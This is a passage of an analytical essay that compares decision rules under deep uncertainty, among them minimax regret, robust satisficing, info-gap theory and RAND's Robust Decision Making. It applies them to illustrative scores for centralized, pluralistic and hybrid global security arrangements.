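Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who fear manipulation could compare each option with the median score in each world instead of the best. With all four options, the medians are 40 in O and 67.5 in D. H falls at most 5 points below the median, C 12.5, P 30 and X 47.5, so this rule chooses H, and exaggerating X's score in O has no effect. But the choice still depends on which options are listed, because adding X to a list of only C and P would change it from P to C.

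### Drawing lots

A lottery between options can have a smaller largest expected regret than any single option. If a civilization chooses C with a probability of 7/15 (about 47 percent) and P otherwise, its expected regret is 35 × 8/15 in O and 40 × 7/15 in D. Both are about 18.7, compared with a largest regret of 35 for P alone. If H is available, the best lottery gives H an 87.5 percent chance and P the rest, which lowers the largest expected regret only from 15 to about 13.1.

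Manski reports a similar gain in medicine, where a planner must choose between two treatments and the data cannot show how patients would have fared on the treatment they didn't receive. A rule that always picks a single treatment can have a regret as high as 1/2, on a scale where 1 is the difference between certain success and certain failure. Randomizing can reduce that maximum to 1/4.

The benefit is much less convincing for a civilization that chooses once. The 18.7 is an average over possible draws, only one of which will happen. The civilization will then have either C or P, and if it has the wrong one, its regret is the full 40 or 35. A hospital that faces the same decision many times can expect its good and bad draws to even out, and it could also give each treatment to half of its patients. A civilization cannot divide itself this way, because a worldwide monopoly on force would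 cover everyone.

The losers would also have good reason to demand another draw. Under P they might have the weapons to force one, but under C nobody could. H offers some of the lottery's benefits without a draw, because it centralizes control of some technologies and leaves the rest dispersed.

### Minimax regret in security games

Randomizing makes more sense for guards, who can change their positions every day. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) applies minimax regret to randomized guarding. In its model, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker observes those frequencies before picking a target. The defender knows the value of each outcome to the defense but only a range for its value to the attacker.

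The example has three targets and one guard. The attacker gains between 0 and 10 by hitting an unguarded target and loses between 0 and 4 by hitting a guarded one. The table gives the defender's payoffs and how often the guard would protect each target under each rule.

| Target | Payoff if guarded | Payoff if unguarded | Guarded under maximin | Guarded under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
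| 1 | −6 | −7 | 100% | 34% |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0% | 22% |

Maximin puts the guard permanently at target 1, which has the lowest payoffs, even though guarding it improves the outcome by only one point. This is the same fault that made C the maximin choice for a gain of 2 points in a nearly hopeless world. With targets 2 and 3 left open, the largest regret is 11, the difference between an unguarded and a guarded attack on target 2. Minimax regret spreads the protection and cuts the largest regret to 6.2.

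With more targets, nobody can check every possible set of attacker payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore start with a random sample of payoff sets and find the strategy whose largest regret on that sample is smallest. They then search for the payoff set where this strategy's regret is largest, add it to the sample, and repeat until the search finds no regret larger than those already in the sample.

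They also use regret to decide which payoffs experts should estimate more precisely, since a better estimate is useful only if it could change the decision. The same method shows which cells of the civilizational table deserve more study. With all four options, H's largest regret is the gap between X's score of 60 and H's score of 35 in O, so those two scores matter most. P's score in O could be anything from 0 to 34 without changing the choice.

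A later application is less favorable to minimax regret. Zhang and Malacaria (2025), in *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, modeled an organization that has a limited budget for protective measures and doesn't know exactly how well each one works. In their simulations, minimax regret led to a higher average risk than a rule that minimizes the product of the risks across all scenarios. Average risk is a natural measure for a company that can survive a bad year, but it is less suitable when one bad outcome could be permanent.

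Zhang and Malacaria define regret as a ratio instead of a difference, which reverses the earlier ranking of C and P. P scores 22 percent as high as C in O (10 against 45), while C scores 58 percent as high as P in D (55 against 95), so C has the smaller worst regret. H scores 78 percent as high as C in O and 84 percent as high as P in D, so it has the smallest worst regret by either measure.

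## Choosing what is good enough in both worlds

Maximin, minimax regret and the other rules for choosing without probabilities all select the best option by some measure. A civilization could instead set a *floor*, the lowest score it would accept, and look for an option that reaches it whether the world turns out to be offense-dominant (O) or defense-dominant (D).

### Two meanings of satisficing

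The economist Herbert Simon introduced *satisficing* in the 1950s as a way to search. The chooser decides what would be acceptable, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first acceptable one. Someone looking for an apartment might take the first one with two bedrooms and a tolerable rent, without viewing any more.

With this method, the order in which options are considered can determine the choice. Suppose a civilization wants a score of at least 30 in both worlds. It looks first at pluralistic security (P), since today's world is close to it, and rejects it because P scores 10 in O. Limited central control (H), which scores 35 and 80, and centralized security (C), which scores 45 and 55, are both good enough, so the civilization chooses whichever it looks at next and never considers the other.

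*Robust satisficing* means comparing all the options and picking the one that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances. *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) gives the example of a student choosing between Brown and Swarthmore to study field biology. If Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown would still be satisfactory if one of them left, but Swarthmore would not. The student can see this without estimating how likely anyone is to leave.

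The two methods also have different justifications. Simon thought people should satisfice because they have limited time and brainpower, whereas an ideal chooser with unlimited capacity should maximize. Schwartz and his colleagues recommend robust satisficing because the evidence is limited, and even an ideal chooser can't calculate a probability that the evidence doesn't support. The second justification fits the choice of a security architecture better, since a civilization could think about four options for as long as it liked.

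One worry is that satisficing permits pointless sacrifices. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, the mathematician Sniedovich (2007) describes a choice between sealed envelopes. One contains either 201 or 202 Australian dollars, and another contains 200. If the chooser requires at least 200 dollars, both are always good enough, although the first always contains more. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing only to shorten the list of options. The chooser can then decide between the remaining ones on other grounds, for instance by dropping any option that another always beats.

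Another of Sniedovich's envelopes is a harder case. It might contain only 2 dollars, but the other five possible amounts are all above 100,000. A floor of 200 still favors the envelope with 201 or 202. That choice seems absurdly cautious when the worst outcome is losing 200 dollars, but it is much more reasonable when missing the floor means the devastation of civilization.

### Applying a floor to the table

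The illustrative scores give these results, including the permanent halt (X):

| Floor | Reach it in both worlds | Reach it in one world |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | C, P, H, X | None |
| 30 | C, H | P (in D), X (in O) |
| 40 | C | P and H (in D), X (in O) |
| 60 | None | P and H (in D), X (in O) |

The choice therefore depends on the floor. Someone can exclude H by raising the floor from 30 to 40, without learning anything new about H, and raising it to 60 excludes every option.

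An option reaches the floor in both worlds exactly when its worst score does. So if people raise the floor until only one option passes in both worlds, that option is always the maximin choice, here C. Schwartz and his colleagues distinguish robust satisficing from preparing for the worst, but the distinction largely disappears when there are only two worlds. With 100 worlds, robust satisficing could rank an option that is good enough in 99 and terrible in the last above one that is good enough in 90 and never terrible.

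Reaching the floor in both worlds also doesn't rule out catastrophe. C's 45 in O includes a 25 percent chance of devastation, but C still passes a floor of 40 because the floor applies to the gamble as a whole rather than to each possible outcome.

### Defending a floor

Sometimes outsiders set the floor. The engineer Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, mentions regulators who require a chance of failure below one in a million per year, or a lifetime of more than 40 years. In other cases people find their floor by asking what they need. A business owner may at first want the firm to last as long as possible, then realize that confidence in another 40 years would be enough.

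No regulator sets a floor for civilizations, so people would have to build one from things they can judge. Suppose they require at least an even chance of avoiding devastation and a future worth at least 60 percent of the best one. Multiplying the two gives a floor of 30, which both C and H pass. But H passes only because its valuable future makes up for its 41 percent chance of avoiding devastation in O. If people apply the two requirements separately, H fails and C barely passes, with a future worth exactly 60. People who care about both requirements should therefore not rely on the product.

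It also helps to test the floor on more than one set of scores. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the RAND researchers who recommend robust satisficing want a strategy to do reasonably well under different values as well as in different futures. We can test this with the three evaluators who disagree about life under C. At a floor of 30, C fails for the pessimist, who scores it 20 in O and 24 in D. Only H passes for all three. But its margin in O is only 5 points, and a pessimist who expects limited authorities to become unlimited might deduct them.

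People should agree on the floor before they see the scores. Otherwise, someone who prefers C can propose a floor of 40, which rules out H, and someone who prefers H can propose 30, which both C and H pass, and argue that H is better in D. People should also report how far the floor could move without changing the result. H passes in both worlds with a floor of up to 35, and C with a floor of up to 45.

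### Counting over every probability

With two worlds, an option can pass in both, one or neither, which is a crude measure of its robustness. A finer method is to consider every probability *p* of an offense-dominant world from 0 to 1 and weight them equally.

Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind in 1966. His *domain criterion* picks the option that has the highest expected score over the largest share of the probabilities. Leaving X aside, the break-even values of *p* put P ahead over 37.5 percent of the range, H over 33.9 percent and C over 28.6 percent, so the rule picks P. But it ignores how much an option wins or loses by. At *p* = 0.5, for example, H beats P by 5 points.

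Robust satisficing uses a different count, the share of probabilities at which an option's expected score reaches the floor. P's expected score is 95 − 85*p*, which is at least 50 as long as *p* is no more than about 0.529. P therefore gets 52.9 percent at a floor of 50. The same calculation for other floors gives:

| Floor | C | P | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | **100%** | 64.7% | 88.9% |
| 50 | 50% | 52.9% | **66.7%** |
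| 60 | 0% | 41.2% | **44.4%** |
| 70 | 0% | **29.4%** | 22.2% |

C and H both pass everywhere at floors up to 35. Above that, C leads up to a floor of about 48, H from there to about 63, and P at higher floors. So a civilization that mainly wants to avoid the worst should choose C or H, and one that would accept only a very good future should choose P, though P may well not provide it.

C's share falls from 100 percent to zero as the floor rises from 45 to 55, because its expected score hardly depends on *p*. This makes H's win at a floor of 50 less secure than it appears in the table. If life under C were worth 67 instead of 60, C would score just over 50 in O and more in D, so it would meet that floor at every *p*.

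Counting also doesn't measure how far an option falls short of the floor. At a floor of 50, P ranks slightly above C, even though C never falls more than 5 points short and P falls 40 points short if the world is certainly offense-dominant. One remedy is to use two floors, a low one that an option must reach in both worlds and a higher one for the count. With floors of 30 and 50, P is eliminated and H ranks above C.

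### Plurality voting and approval voting

Mogensen and Thorstad use an election analogy to argue for counting where an option is good enough instead of where it is best. In the analogy, each admissible probability is a voter. Starr's criterion works like plurality voting, where everyone votes for one favorite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, where everyone votes for all the candidates they find acceptable.

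Under plurality voting, two similar options can split their supporters' votes and lose to an option that fewer people prefer. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this with climate policy. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies, and 40 percent want the tax alone. The combined policy wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of it, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may split 30–30 and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most people who like one version would vote for the other too, so offering both does no harm.

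The same thing can happen to P. Suppose someone proposes a second version of pluralistic security, with a treaty on sharing disease surveillance, that scores 14 in O and 94 in D. The original version is now best when *p* is below 0.2, and the new one from 0.2 to 0.4. Each gets 20 percent of the range, so H wins Starr's count with 31.4 percent. Yet some version of P is best over 40 percent of the range, which is more than before. If we count approvals at a floor of 50, H gets 66.7 percent, the new version 55 percent and the original 52.9 percent, and adding the new version doesn't lower the others' shares.

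This is a serious problem for Starr's criterion because the division into options is largely arbitrary. Anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. Voters can avoid splitting their vote by agreeing to support a single candidate, but the criterion has no way to recombine the probability split among versions of a policy.

Mogensen and Thorstad concede that approval voting might be better than plurality voting and still be worse than some third method. One candidate is to choose the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats each of the others head to head. Here that is H, which beats P at 62.5 percent of the probabilities and C at 71.4 percent. Approval voting elects H with a floor of 50, but C with a floor of 40 and P with a floor of 70. A head-to-head count needs no floor, but with only two worlds it always favors the option that is best at *p* = 0.5, which the equal-probability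 rule also chooses.

### A fixed floor or a limit on regret

The RAND researchers usually define "good enough" by regret, so an option is good enough in a world if it does close enough to as well as the best option available there. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the researchers use this definition because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in retrospect.

Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed floor because a limit on regret makes the result depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose an option passes in a world if its regret there is at most 20. With C, P and H on the list, only H passes in both worlds. Adding X raises H's regret in O from 10 to 25, after which each of the four options passes in exactly one world. With a fixed floor of 30, C and H pass in both worlds and P in one, whether or not X is on the list.

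They think a fixed floor is especially important for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, we would still call it a catastrophe, but regret would be zero because no available option would have done better. Similarly, if offense were so dominant that C scored 12 in O, P 10 and H 11, every option would pass a regret limit of 20 even though devastation was almost certain. With a fixed floor of 30, all three would count as inadequate.

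But the fixed floor doesn't help people choose in that situation, because C, P and H would all fail in O and pass in D. The limit on regret would at least exclude C, whose regret in D is 40. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed floor to find out whether any option is safe enough, and to turn to regret if none is.

### Whether counting brings the probabilities back

People usually adopt robust satisficing because they don't want to assign probabilities. But to tell which option is good enough over a wider range, they have to measure the range. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this measure is itself a probability. Starr openly used probabilities of probabilities, and anyone who gives equal weight to every value of *p* ends up with an average of 0.5, which they could have used from the start.

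In an early paper on robustness, published in 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their measure, which counts acceptable outcomes, is equivalent to the equal-probability rule if every acceptable outcome scores 1 and every other outcome scores 0.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer. A probability measure applies to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, but a set of admissible probabilities may have no correct member. If the evidence is vague, the right response may be to hold the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6, with no single value being correct. The weight on 0.3 is then more like a committee member's share of the votes than the chance that 0.3 is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how many people this will persuade, and point out that writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

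The answer doesn't work for worlds, because exactly one world is the real one. Giving worlds equal weight therefore looks the same as treating them as equally likely. This can matter a lot. In the four worlds in which the offense-defense balance depends on the architecture, C meets a floor of 50 in two ("D under both" and "O only under P"), and so does P ("D under both" and "O only under C"), so the count is a tie. But with the illustrative probabilities used earlier, C has a 90 percent chance of being good enough and P only 50 percent. The count is tied because it gives a world with a probability of 2 percent as much weight as one with a probability of 42 percent.

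Sometimes, though, the weights make no difference. At a floor of 50, each option passes from *p* = 0 up to a limit, which is 0.5 for C, 0.529 for P and 0.667 for H. H passes wherever C or P does, and also at some higher values of *p*, so no weights could rank either above H. Starr's criterion can't have this advantage, because the ranges in which different options are best don't overlap, so the comparison always depends on the weights.

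X is different because it reaches 50 only when *p* is at least 0.75, where H fails. People therefore have to decide how much weight those high probabilities deserve before they can rank H above X, so the objection about hidden probabilities applies fully to that ranking. It has little force against the ranking of C, P and H at this floor.

### Info-gap theory

Ben-Haim's *info-gap decision theory* avoids counting. Analysts start from a best estimate and work out how wrong it could be before an option stops being good enough. For the security table, the steps are:

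1. Choose a best estimate of *p*, say 0.3, and a floor, say 50.
2. Widen the range around the estimate, from 0.2–0.4 to 0.1–0.5 and so on.
3. For each option, find the largest error at which even the lowest expected score in the range still reaches the floor. This is the option's *robustness*.
4. Pick the option with the greatest robustness.

H's expected score falls to 50 when *p* reaches 0.667, so its robustness is 0.367. H is the most robust option, since P's robustness is 0.229 and C's is 0.2. X is excluded because it scores 32 at the estimate, which is already below 50. Overestimating *p* doesn't matter for C, P and H, since they all score higher as *p* falls.

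Schwartz and his colleagues stress that this requires no view about how likely the errors are. In their example, nobody knows how wrong an estimate of 1 centimeter of sea level rise per decade is, but people can still ask which policy would be acceptable over the widest range of errors.

Robustness declines as the floor rises, and the ranking can change. At a floor of 60, H is still more robust than P, by 0.144 to 0.112. At 65, P leads by 0.053 to 0.033. At a floor of 69.5, the most people can expect at the estimate, only P qualifies, and its robustness is zero because it would fall below the floor if *p* were any higher than estimated. Ben-Haim concludes that whether people should keep a familiar arrangement or adopt a promising new one depends on what they need.

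The result also depends on which errors people consider. If *p* really is 0.3 but the scores are too optimistic, P's scores could be 19.5 points too high in both worlds before its expected score fell below 50, H's could be 16.5 points too high, and C's only 2. So P is more robust than H to errors in the scores, although H is more robust to errors in *p*. This weakens the case for H, whose scores are especially doubtful because nobody has ever run a limited world authority. Analysts could test both kinds of error together, but they would have to decide how many points of error in a score equal an error of 0.1 in *p*.

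Ben-Haim also claims that robust choices are often likely to succeed. His evidence includes foraging animals and financial markets, where competitors would eliminate anyone who kept choosing badly. This is weak support for applying the claim to a civilization's security architecture, because a civilization makes that choice once and has no competitors to learn from.

### An application to defense spending

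*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) is the closest application to the present question. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty without known probabilities. The paper models a country that divides its defense budget between two kinds of forces. Precision weapons and information networks reduce the average damage from an attack more effectively, but can fail catastrophically. Large traditional forces are better at preventing extreme damage. The government has estimates of the chance of an attack and of the likely damage, but doesn't trust them.

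Ben-Gad and his colleagues first find the budget that would be best if the estimates were right. They then set a limit on how much welfare the government will accept losing compared with that budget, and look for the spending that can withstand the largest percentage error in both estimates without exceeding the limit.

| Largest loss accepted | Spending on precision forces | Spending on traditional forces | Error tolerated | Expected loss if the estimates are right |
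|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 30% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 67% | 4.9% |

(Spending is a share of the economy's resources, and losses are the equivalent in lost consumption.)

As the government demands more robustness, spending on traditional forces rises more than fivefold, while spending on precision forces less than doubles. The exact numbers mean little, because Ben-Gad and his colleagues chose the formulas behind them for illustration. In the last column, a government prepared to lose 5 percent gives up only 0.3 percent if its estimates turn out to be right, so robustness can require little sacrifice. Choosing H over P is a similar trade. At *p* = 0.3, it lowers the expected score by 3 points and raises the tolerable error in *p* from 0.229 to 0.367.

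They support the model with two historical cases. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American battalion of about 1,000 soldiers captured a bridge near Baghdad. Its commander had been warned of one Iraqi brigade, but three attacked, with 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers. The new information network had failed, and the battalion relied on heavy armor that the army was planning to phase out. The other case is the Maginot Line, which France built to keep casualties low. Its fatal gap was in the Ardennes, where Marshal Pétain had declared the terrain impassable to tanks.

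The French case fits their conclusions poorly. They suggest that a desire for robustness may explain why military planners are so conservative. But by their own account, Charles de Gaulle's plan for fast armored forces, the newer idea, might have been more robust. The French rejected it partly because it implied higher casualties, and the static line seemed safe at the time. People choosing between C, P and H could make the same mistake, because an option is robust only against the errors that somebody thought to test.

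### Searching only around the first guess

Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap theory, disputes Ben-Haim's claim that it is radically different from earlier theories and proves that it is a special case of maximin. The info-gap choice is exactly the maximin choice in a game where the chooser picks an option and a size for the range of error, and nature then picks the worst value within that range. The chooser's payoff is the size of the range if the option still reaches the floor, and zero if it doesn't. The proof undermines Ben-Haim's claim to originality, but it doesn't make info-gap's advice bad.

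Sniedovich's more important criticism, made in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), is that the theory has an "inherent local orientation", meaning that the analysis starts at the estimate and works outward. If the uncertainty is as severe as info-gap theorists assume, the estimate may be very far from the truth, and then it is strange to search the area around it. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), he adds that the theory measures only the size of the safe region around an estimate, not how wrong people can be and still get an acceptable result.

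An analyst who starts at *p* = 0.3 discards X immediately, because X is not good enough there. But if *p* is really 0.8, X is the only option that reaches 50. An analyst who started at 0.8 would have chosen X, and info-gap theory provides no way to decide which starting point is better.

The starting point matters less among C, P and H, however, because all three fail only when *p* is too high. Analysts can also repeat the calculation from every estimate they consider defensible. At a floor of 50, H is the most robust option from any starting point between 0.2 and 0.6, even with X on the list, and it remains so up to about 0.667. X becomes the most robust option at 0.75. Between about 0.667 and 0.75, none of the four options is good enough, so a civilization that thought *p* was about 0.7 would have to accept a lower floor or find a better option.

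## Testing the options by simulation over many futures

The decision table sorts all possible futures into two or four worlds and gives each option a single score in each world. Futures within the same world can be very different. In an offense-dominant world, for example, a handful of people might attempt a catastrophic attack each century or each week. RAND's *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) method replaces the table's columns with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.

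*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision-making (RDM) as the usual analysis run backward. Planners using RDM start with a plan, often the current one, and ask what would have to happen for it to fail. Normally, they would predict the future first and then choose a plan to suit the prediction.

### How the method works

An RDM analysis goes roughly as follows:

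1. The people with a stake in the decision state their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts build a computer model that calculates how each option would turn out under a given set of assumptions.
3. They pick many sets of assumptions, spread over the plausible range. Each set is one future.
4. They run every option in every future and score the results, either by regret or by whether the option reaches a floor.
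5. They look for conditions that the failures have in common. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
6. They change the options to cope with those conditions and run the model again, until the people making the decision accept the risks that remain.

A water agency in Southern California went through these steps with RAND's help. Its 2005 plan relied on large increases in groundwater and recycled water, and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, economic conditions and how well the agency carried it out. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate. The plan failed in 120 of the futures.

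RAND had varied six uncertain quantities, but costs were high when three conditions occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well. The managers could therefore discuss three conditions instead of 200 simulations. A revised plan kept the same early investments but added a check every five years on whether supply was falling behind demand, and it failed in about 30 simulations. The agency chose a version of this plan with extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25.

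Computer programs often find such conditions by starting with the full range of every assumption and repeatedly cutting off a thin slice where failures are rare, until most of the remaining futures are failures. Cutting further removes more successes but also some failures, so analysts have to decide how many failures to leave unexplained.

The count of 120 failures in 200 futures depends on which futures RAND included, so it doesn't mean the plan has a 60 percent chance of failure. The three conditions identified by scenario discovery depend much less on that selection. Someone who thinks a 10 percent fall in rainfall is very unlikely can accept the same finding and conclude that the plan is fairly safe.

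### A study of carbon taxes and subsidies

Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early form of this method to study climate policy. Economic theory generally favors a carbon tax over subsidies for clean technology. But a subsidy may be worth its cost if early users help later ones by bringing down the technology's price or showing how well it works. Nobody knew how large those benefits would be.

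Their model contained many producers in a simulated world economy. Each chose among energy technologies with high emissions (such as coal), medium emissions (such as natural gas) or low emissions (such as renewables or new nuclear plants). Producers differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much they disliked risk. They learned about a new technology by asking a sample of other producers who had used it, and its cost could fall as more producers adopted it.

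The model had more than 40 parameters, many of them without good evidence. Robalino and Lempert set a plausible range for the uncertain ones and discarded combinations that conflicted with what people already knew. Each combination had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995, and it could not let a new technology grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. A computer search found 1,611 combinations that passed. Their projections of yearly carbon emissions over the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

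They compared three policies:

- **Tax only.** The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year. It went back to $100 if the world economy started to shrink.
- **Subsidy only.** The government paid 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. The subsidy ended for good once that technology had more than half of the market, or if it had less than 20 percent after 15 years.
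- **Combined.** The government used both.

Varying every parameter at once would have taken too long and made the results hard to interpret. Robalino and Lempert therefore analyzed the 1,611 combinations statistically to find which parameters most affected the future market share of low-emission technology. They chose four: how quickly the technology's cost fell with use, how many others each producer learned from, how much producers disliked risk, and how much their preferences differed. They added the severity of climate damage as a fifth. They then tested the policies on a grid of values for these five parameters and kept the others at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret, measured in world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

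As standard theory predicts, the tax alone was best when producers were similar, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. When these effects were larger, the combined policy was best, and it also made economic output less variable. A subsidy alone was not an adequate response to climate change in any case tested.

Differences between producers favored the combined policy by creating a group of willing early adopters, but beyond a certain point more variety had no further effect. Low or high risk aversion also favored the combined policy, while moderate risk aversion favored the tax. If producers hardly minded risk, a subsidy sped up adoption at little cost. If they minded it a great deal, a few bad early experiences could put everyone off for years, and a subsidy got the technology past that stage.

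Robalino and Lempert brought in probabilities only at this point. They found that the combined policy had the higher expected value once the odds of the favorable conditions reached about 1 to 2, or roughly one chance in three. Two people who put the chance at 40 and 90 percent could therefore support the same policy. This threshold is a break-even probability like those for C, P and H, except that it came from a simulation instead of a two-column table.

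Finally, they searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters, including those they had earlier held at their averages, for other cases where the tax alone did better. They found some where producers did not learn from one another, some where producers learned little and all had the same preferences, and some where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. At some other points the results varied too much to show which policy was better. This search can't rule out further exceptions, but it is a good check on conclusions drawn from only five parameters.

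The weak point is the model itself, because trying 1,611 combinations of parameters does not protect against an error they all share. Robalino and Lempert call their models and data very crude and say that real producers almost certainly don't learn by questioning a random sample of others. They also mention that the results were less favorable to the combined policy in an earlier version, in which damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the total carbon dioxide in the air.

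### A small model of the security choice

A model of centralized security (C) and pluralistic security (P) can be small enough to check by hand. The numbers below are invented, like those in the decision table.

Suppose *N* actors each attempt a catastrophic attack with yearly probability *a*, and defenses stop a share *s* of the attempts. Under P, the yearly chance that an attack succeeds is then about *N* × *a* × (1 − *s*). Under C, the danger is that someone captures the authority and can never be removed, which has yearly probability *c*. If the yearly chance of disaster is *h*, the chance of lasting 100 years without one is (1 − *h*)^100.

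With *a* = 0.001, somebody attempts an attack about once every ten years if there are 100 actors, and about once a year if there are 1,000. The table gives P's chance of lasting 100 years in each case.

| Share of attacks stopped (*s*) | P with 100 actors | P with 1,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.97 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.997 | 97% | 74% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

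If *c* is 0.003, C has a 74 percent chance of lasting 100 years, so C and P tie at *s* = 0.97 with 100 actors and at *s* = 0.997 with 1,000. In general, they tie when the share of attacks that get through, 1 − *s*, equals *c* / (*N* × *a*). With ten times as many actors, that share has to be a tenth as large for P to match C.

The share *s* is the closest thing in this model to the mature offense-defense balance, but knowing it isn't enough to choose between P and C. If defenses stop 99 percent of attacks, P is safer than C with 100 actors (90 percent against 74) but much more dangerous with 1,000 (37 percent against 74). The number of people who can attempt an attack and how often they try matter as much as how good the defenses are.

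Suppose a civilization wants at least an 80 percent chance of lasting the century. P falls short of that when its yearly hazard is above about 0.0022, and C falls short when *c* is above the same value.

### Testing the model in 81 futures

A real analysis would use thousands of futures, but three values for each quantity are enough to show the steps. Let *N* be 10, 100 or 1,000, *a* be 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01, *s* be 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, and *c* be 0.001, 0.003 or 0.01. All combinations of these values give 81 futures. P reaches the 80 percent floor in 51 of them and C in 27. Both reach it in 17, and neither does in 20.

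P fails in 30 futures. Of these, 21 are among the 24 futures in which there are at least 100 actors, each attempts an attack with a yearly probability of at least 0.001, and defenses stop no more than 99 percent. In the other nine failures, two of these three quantities have their most dangerous value and the third has its safest. C fails whenever *c* is 0.003 or 0.01, whatever the other values are.

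Minimax regret picks C, even though P reaches the floor in almost twice as many futures, because C's largest regret is smaller, at about 63 percentage points against about 90 for P. P's largest regret occurs in futures where C would probably have lasted and P had almost no chance.

Both results depend on which futures the analyst includes. Leaving out the futures with the best defenses (*s* = 0.999) lowers P's success rate from 63 to 50 percent. Adding futures in which the authority has a 10 percent yearly chance of capture raises C's largest regret to nearly 100 points, and P becomes the minimax regret choice. But the floor for P's yearly hazard stays at 0.0022 in either case, so the conditions for failure are safer to report than the counts.

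The next step is to revise the options. Suppose the independent actors pay into a common fund for one another's defenses, so that *s* is never below 0.99. The revised P reaches the floor in 60 futures instead of 51. Each of the 21 remaining failures has an average of at least one attempted attack a year, which suggests that the next revision should reduce the number of attempts. In a strongly offense-dominant world, however, no amount of money buys defenses this good, so the fund would help P least in the futures where P most needs help.

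People who favor C would try to reduce the risk of capture, *c*. If they could halve it, perhaps by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of force, C would reach the floor in 54 futures instead of 27. The model can't show whether such a rule would halve the risk, because that is a question about institutions. The comparison does show that it would be unfair to improve one option several times and leave the other unchanged.

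Robalino and Lempert's question about probabilities can also be asked here. If there are 100 actors, *a* = 0.001, *c* = 0.003, and defenses will stop either 90 or 99.9 percent of attacks, P has a better overall chance than C as long as the probability of the weaker defenses is below about 40 percent.

### What the model leaves out

The model measures only the chance of avoiding a disaster, not how good life would be otherwise. In the earlier scoring, a decent authority was worth 90 and a surviving pluralistic civilization 100. With those values, C and P tie at *s* = 0.96 instead of 0.97. If permanent tyranny is worth −100 instead of 0, they tie at about 0.91, so the value placed on tyranny matters more here than the ten-point difference between the two good outcomes.

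It also assumes that C prevents every attack. If attacks still succeed under C with a yearly probability of 0.003, C's chance of lasting the century falls from 74 to 55 percent and the tie moves to *s* = 0.94. The model of P leaves out the danger of war between great powers. Adding a yearly risk of 0.001 from such wars would move the original tie from 0.97 to 0.98.

Attacks may not be independent either. For example, someone might publish a method that many people try at once. With 100 actors, *a* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.99, P has a 90 percent chance of lasting the century if the attempts are independent. If the same average number of attempts came in waves of 100 every thousand years or so, and defenses still stopped 99 percent of them, the chance would rise to 94 percent, because more of the successful attacks would happen together and a civilization can only be destroyed once. But if the attempts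 came in waves of ten about once a century and each wave overwhelmed the defenders, the chance would be only 37 percent. Correlation is therefore dangerous for P mainly when defenders can't cope with many attacks at once.

Attackers also learn from their failures. If defenses let through 1 percent of attacks at first and that share grows by 3 percent a year, to 1.03 percent in the second year, P's chance of lasting the century falls from 90 to about 54 percent. If defenders learn faster and the share shrinks by 3 percent a year, P's chance rises to 97 percent. There should be less of this learning once technology has mostly stopped changing, though attackers could still discover the routines and gaps of a particular defense.

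Analysts could add all of these features, but the result would be hard to check. Robalino and Lempert could reject combinations that didn't reproduce the economy of 1995, but nobody has comparable data about mature technology. The historical record doesn't help much, because *N* and *a* describe the use of weapons that may not exist yet. A larger model of the security choice could therefore have many more parameters than this one, with almost no data to rule out wrong values.

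### Evidence that RDM improves decisions

RAND's best-known success concerned the federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress created the guarantee to bring them back. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew it, and one concern was whether it saved taxpayers money. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities in thousands of combinations and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay.

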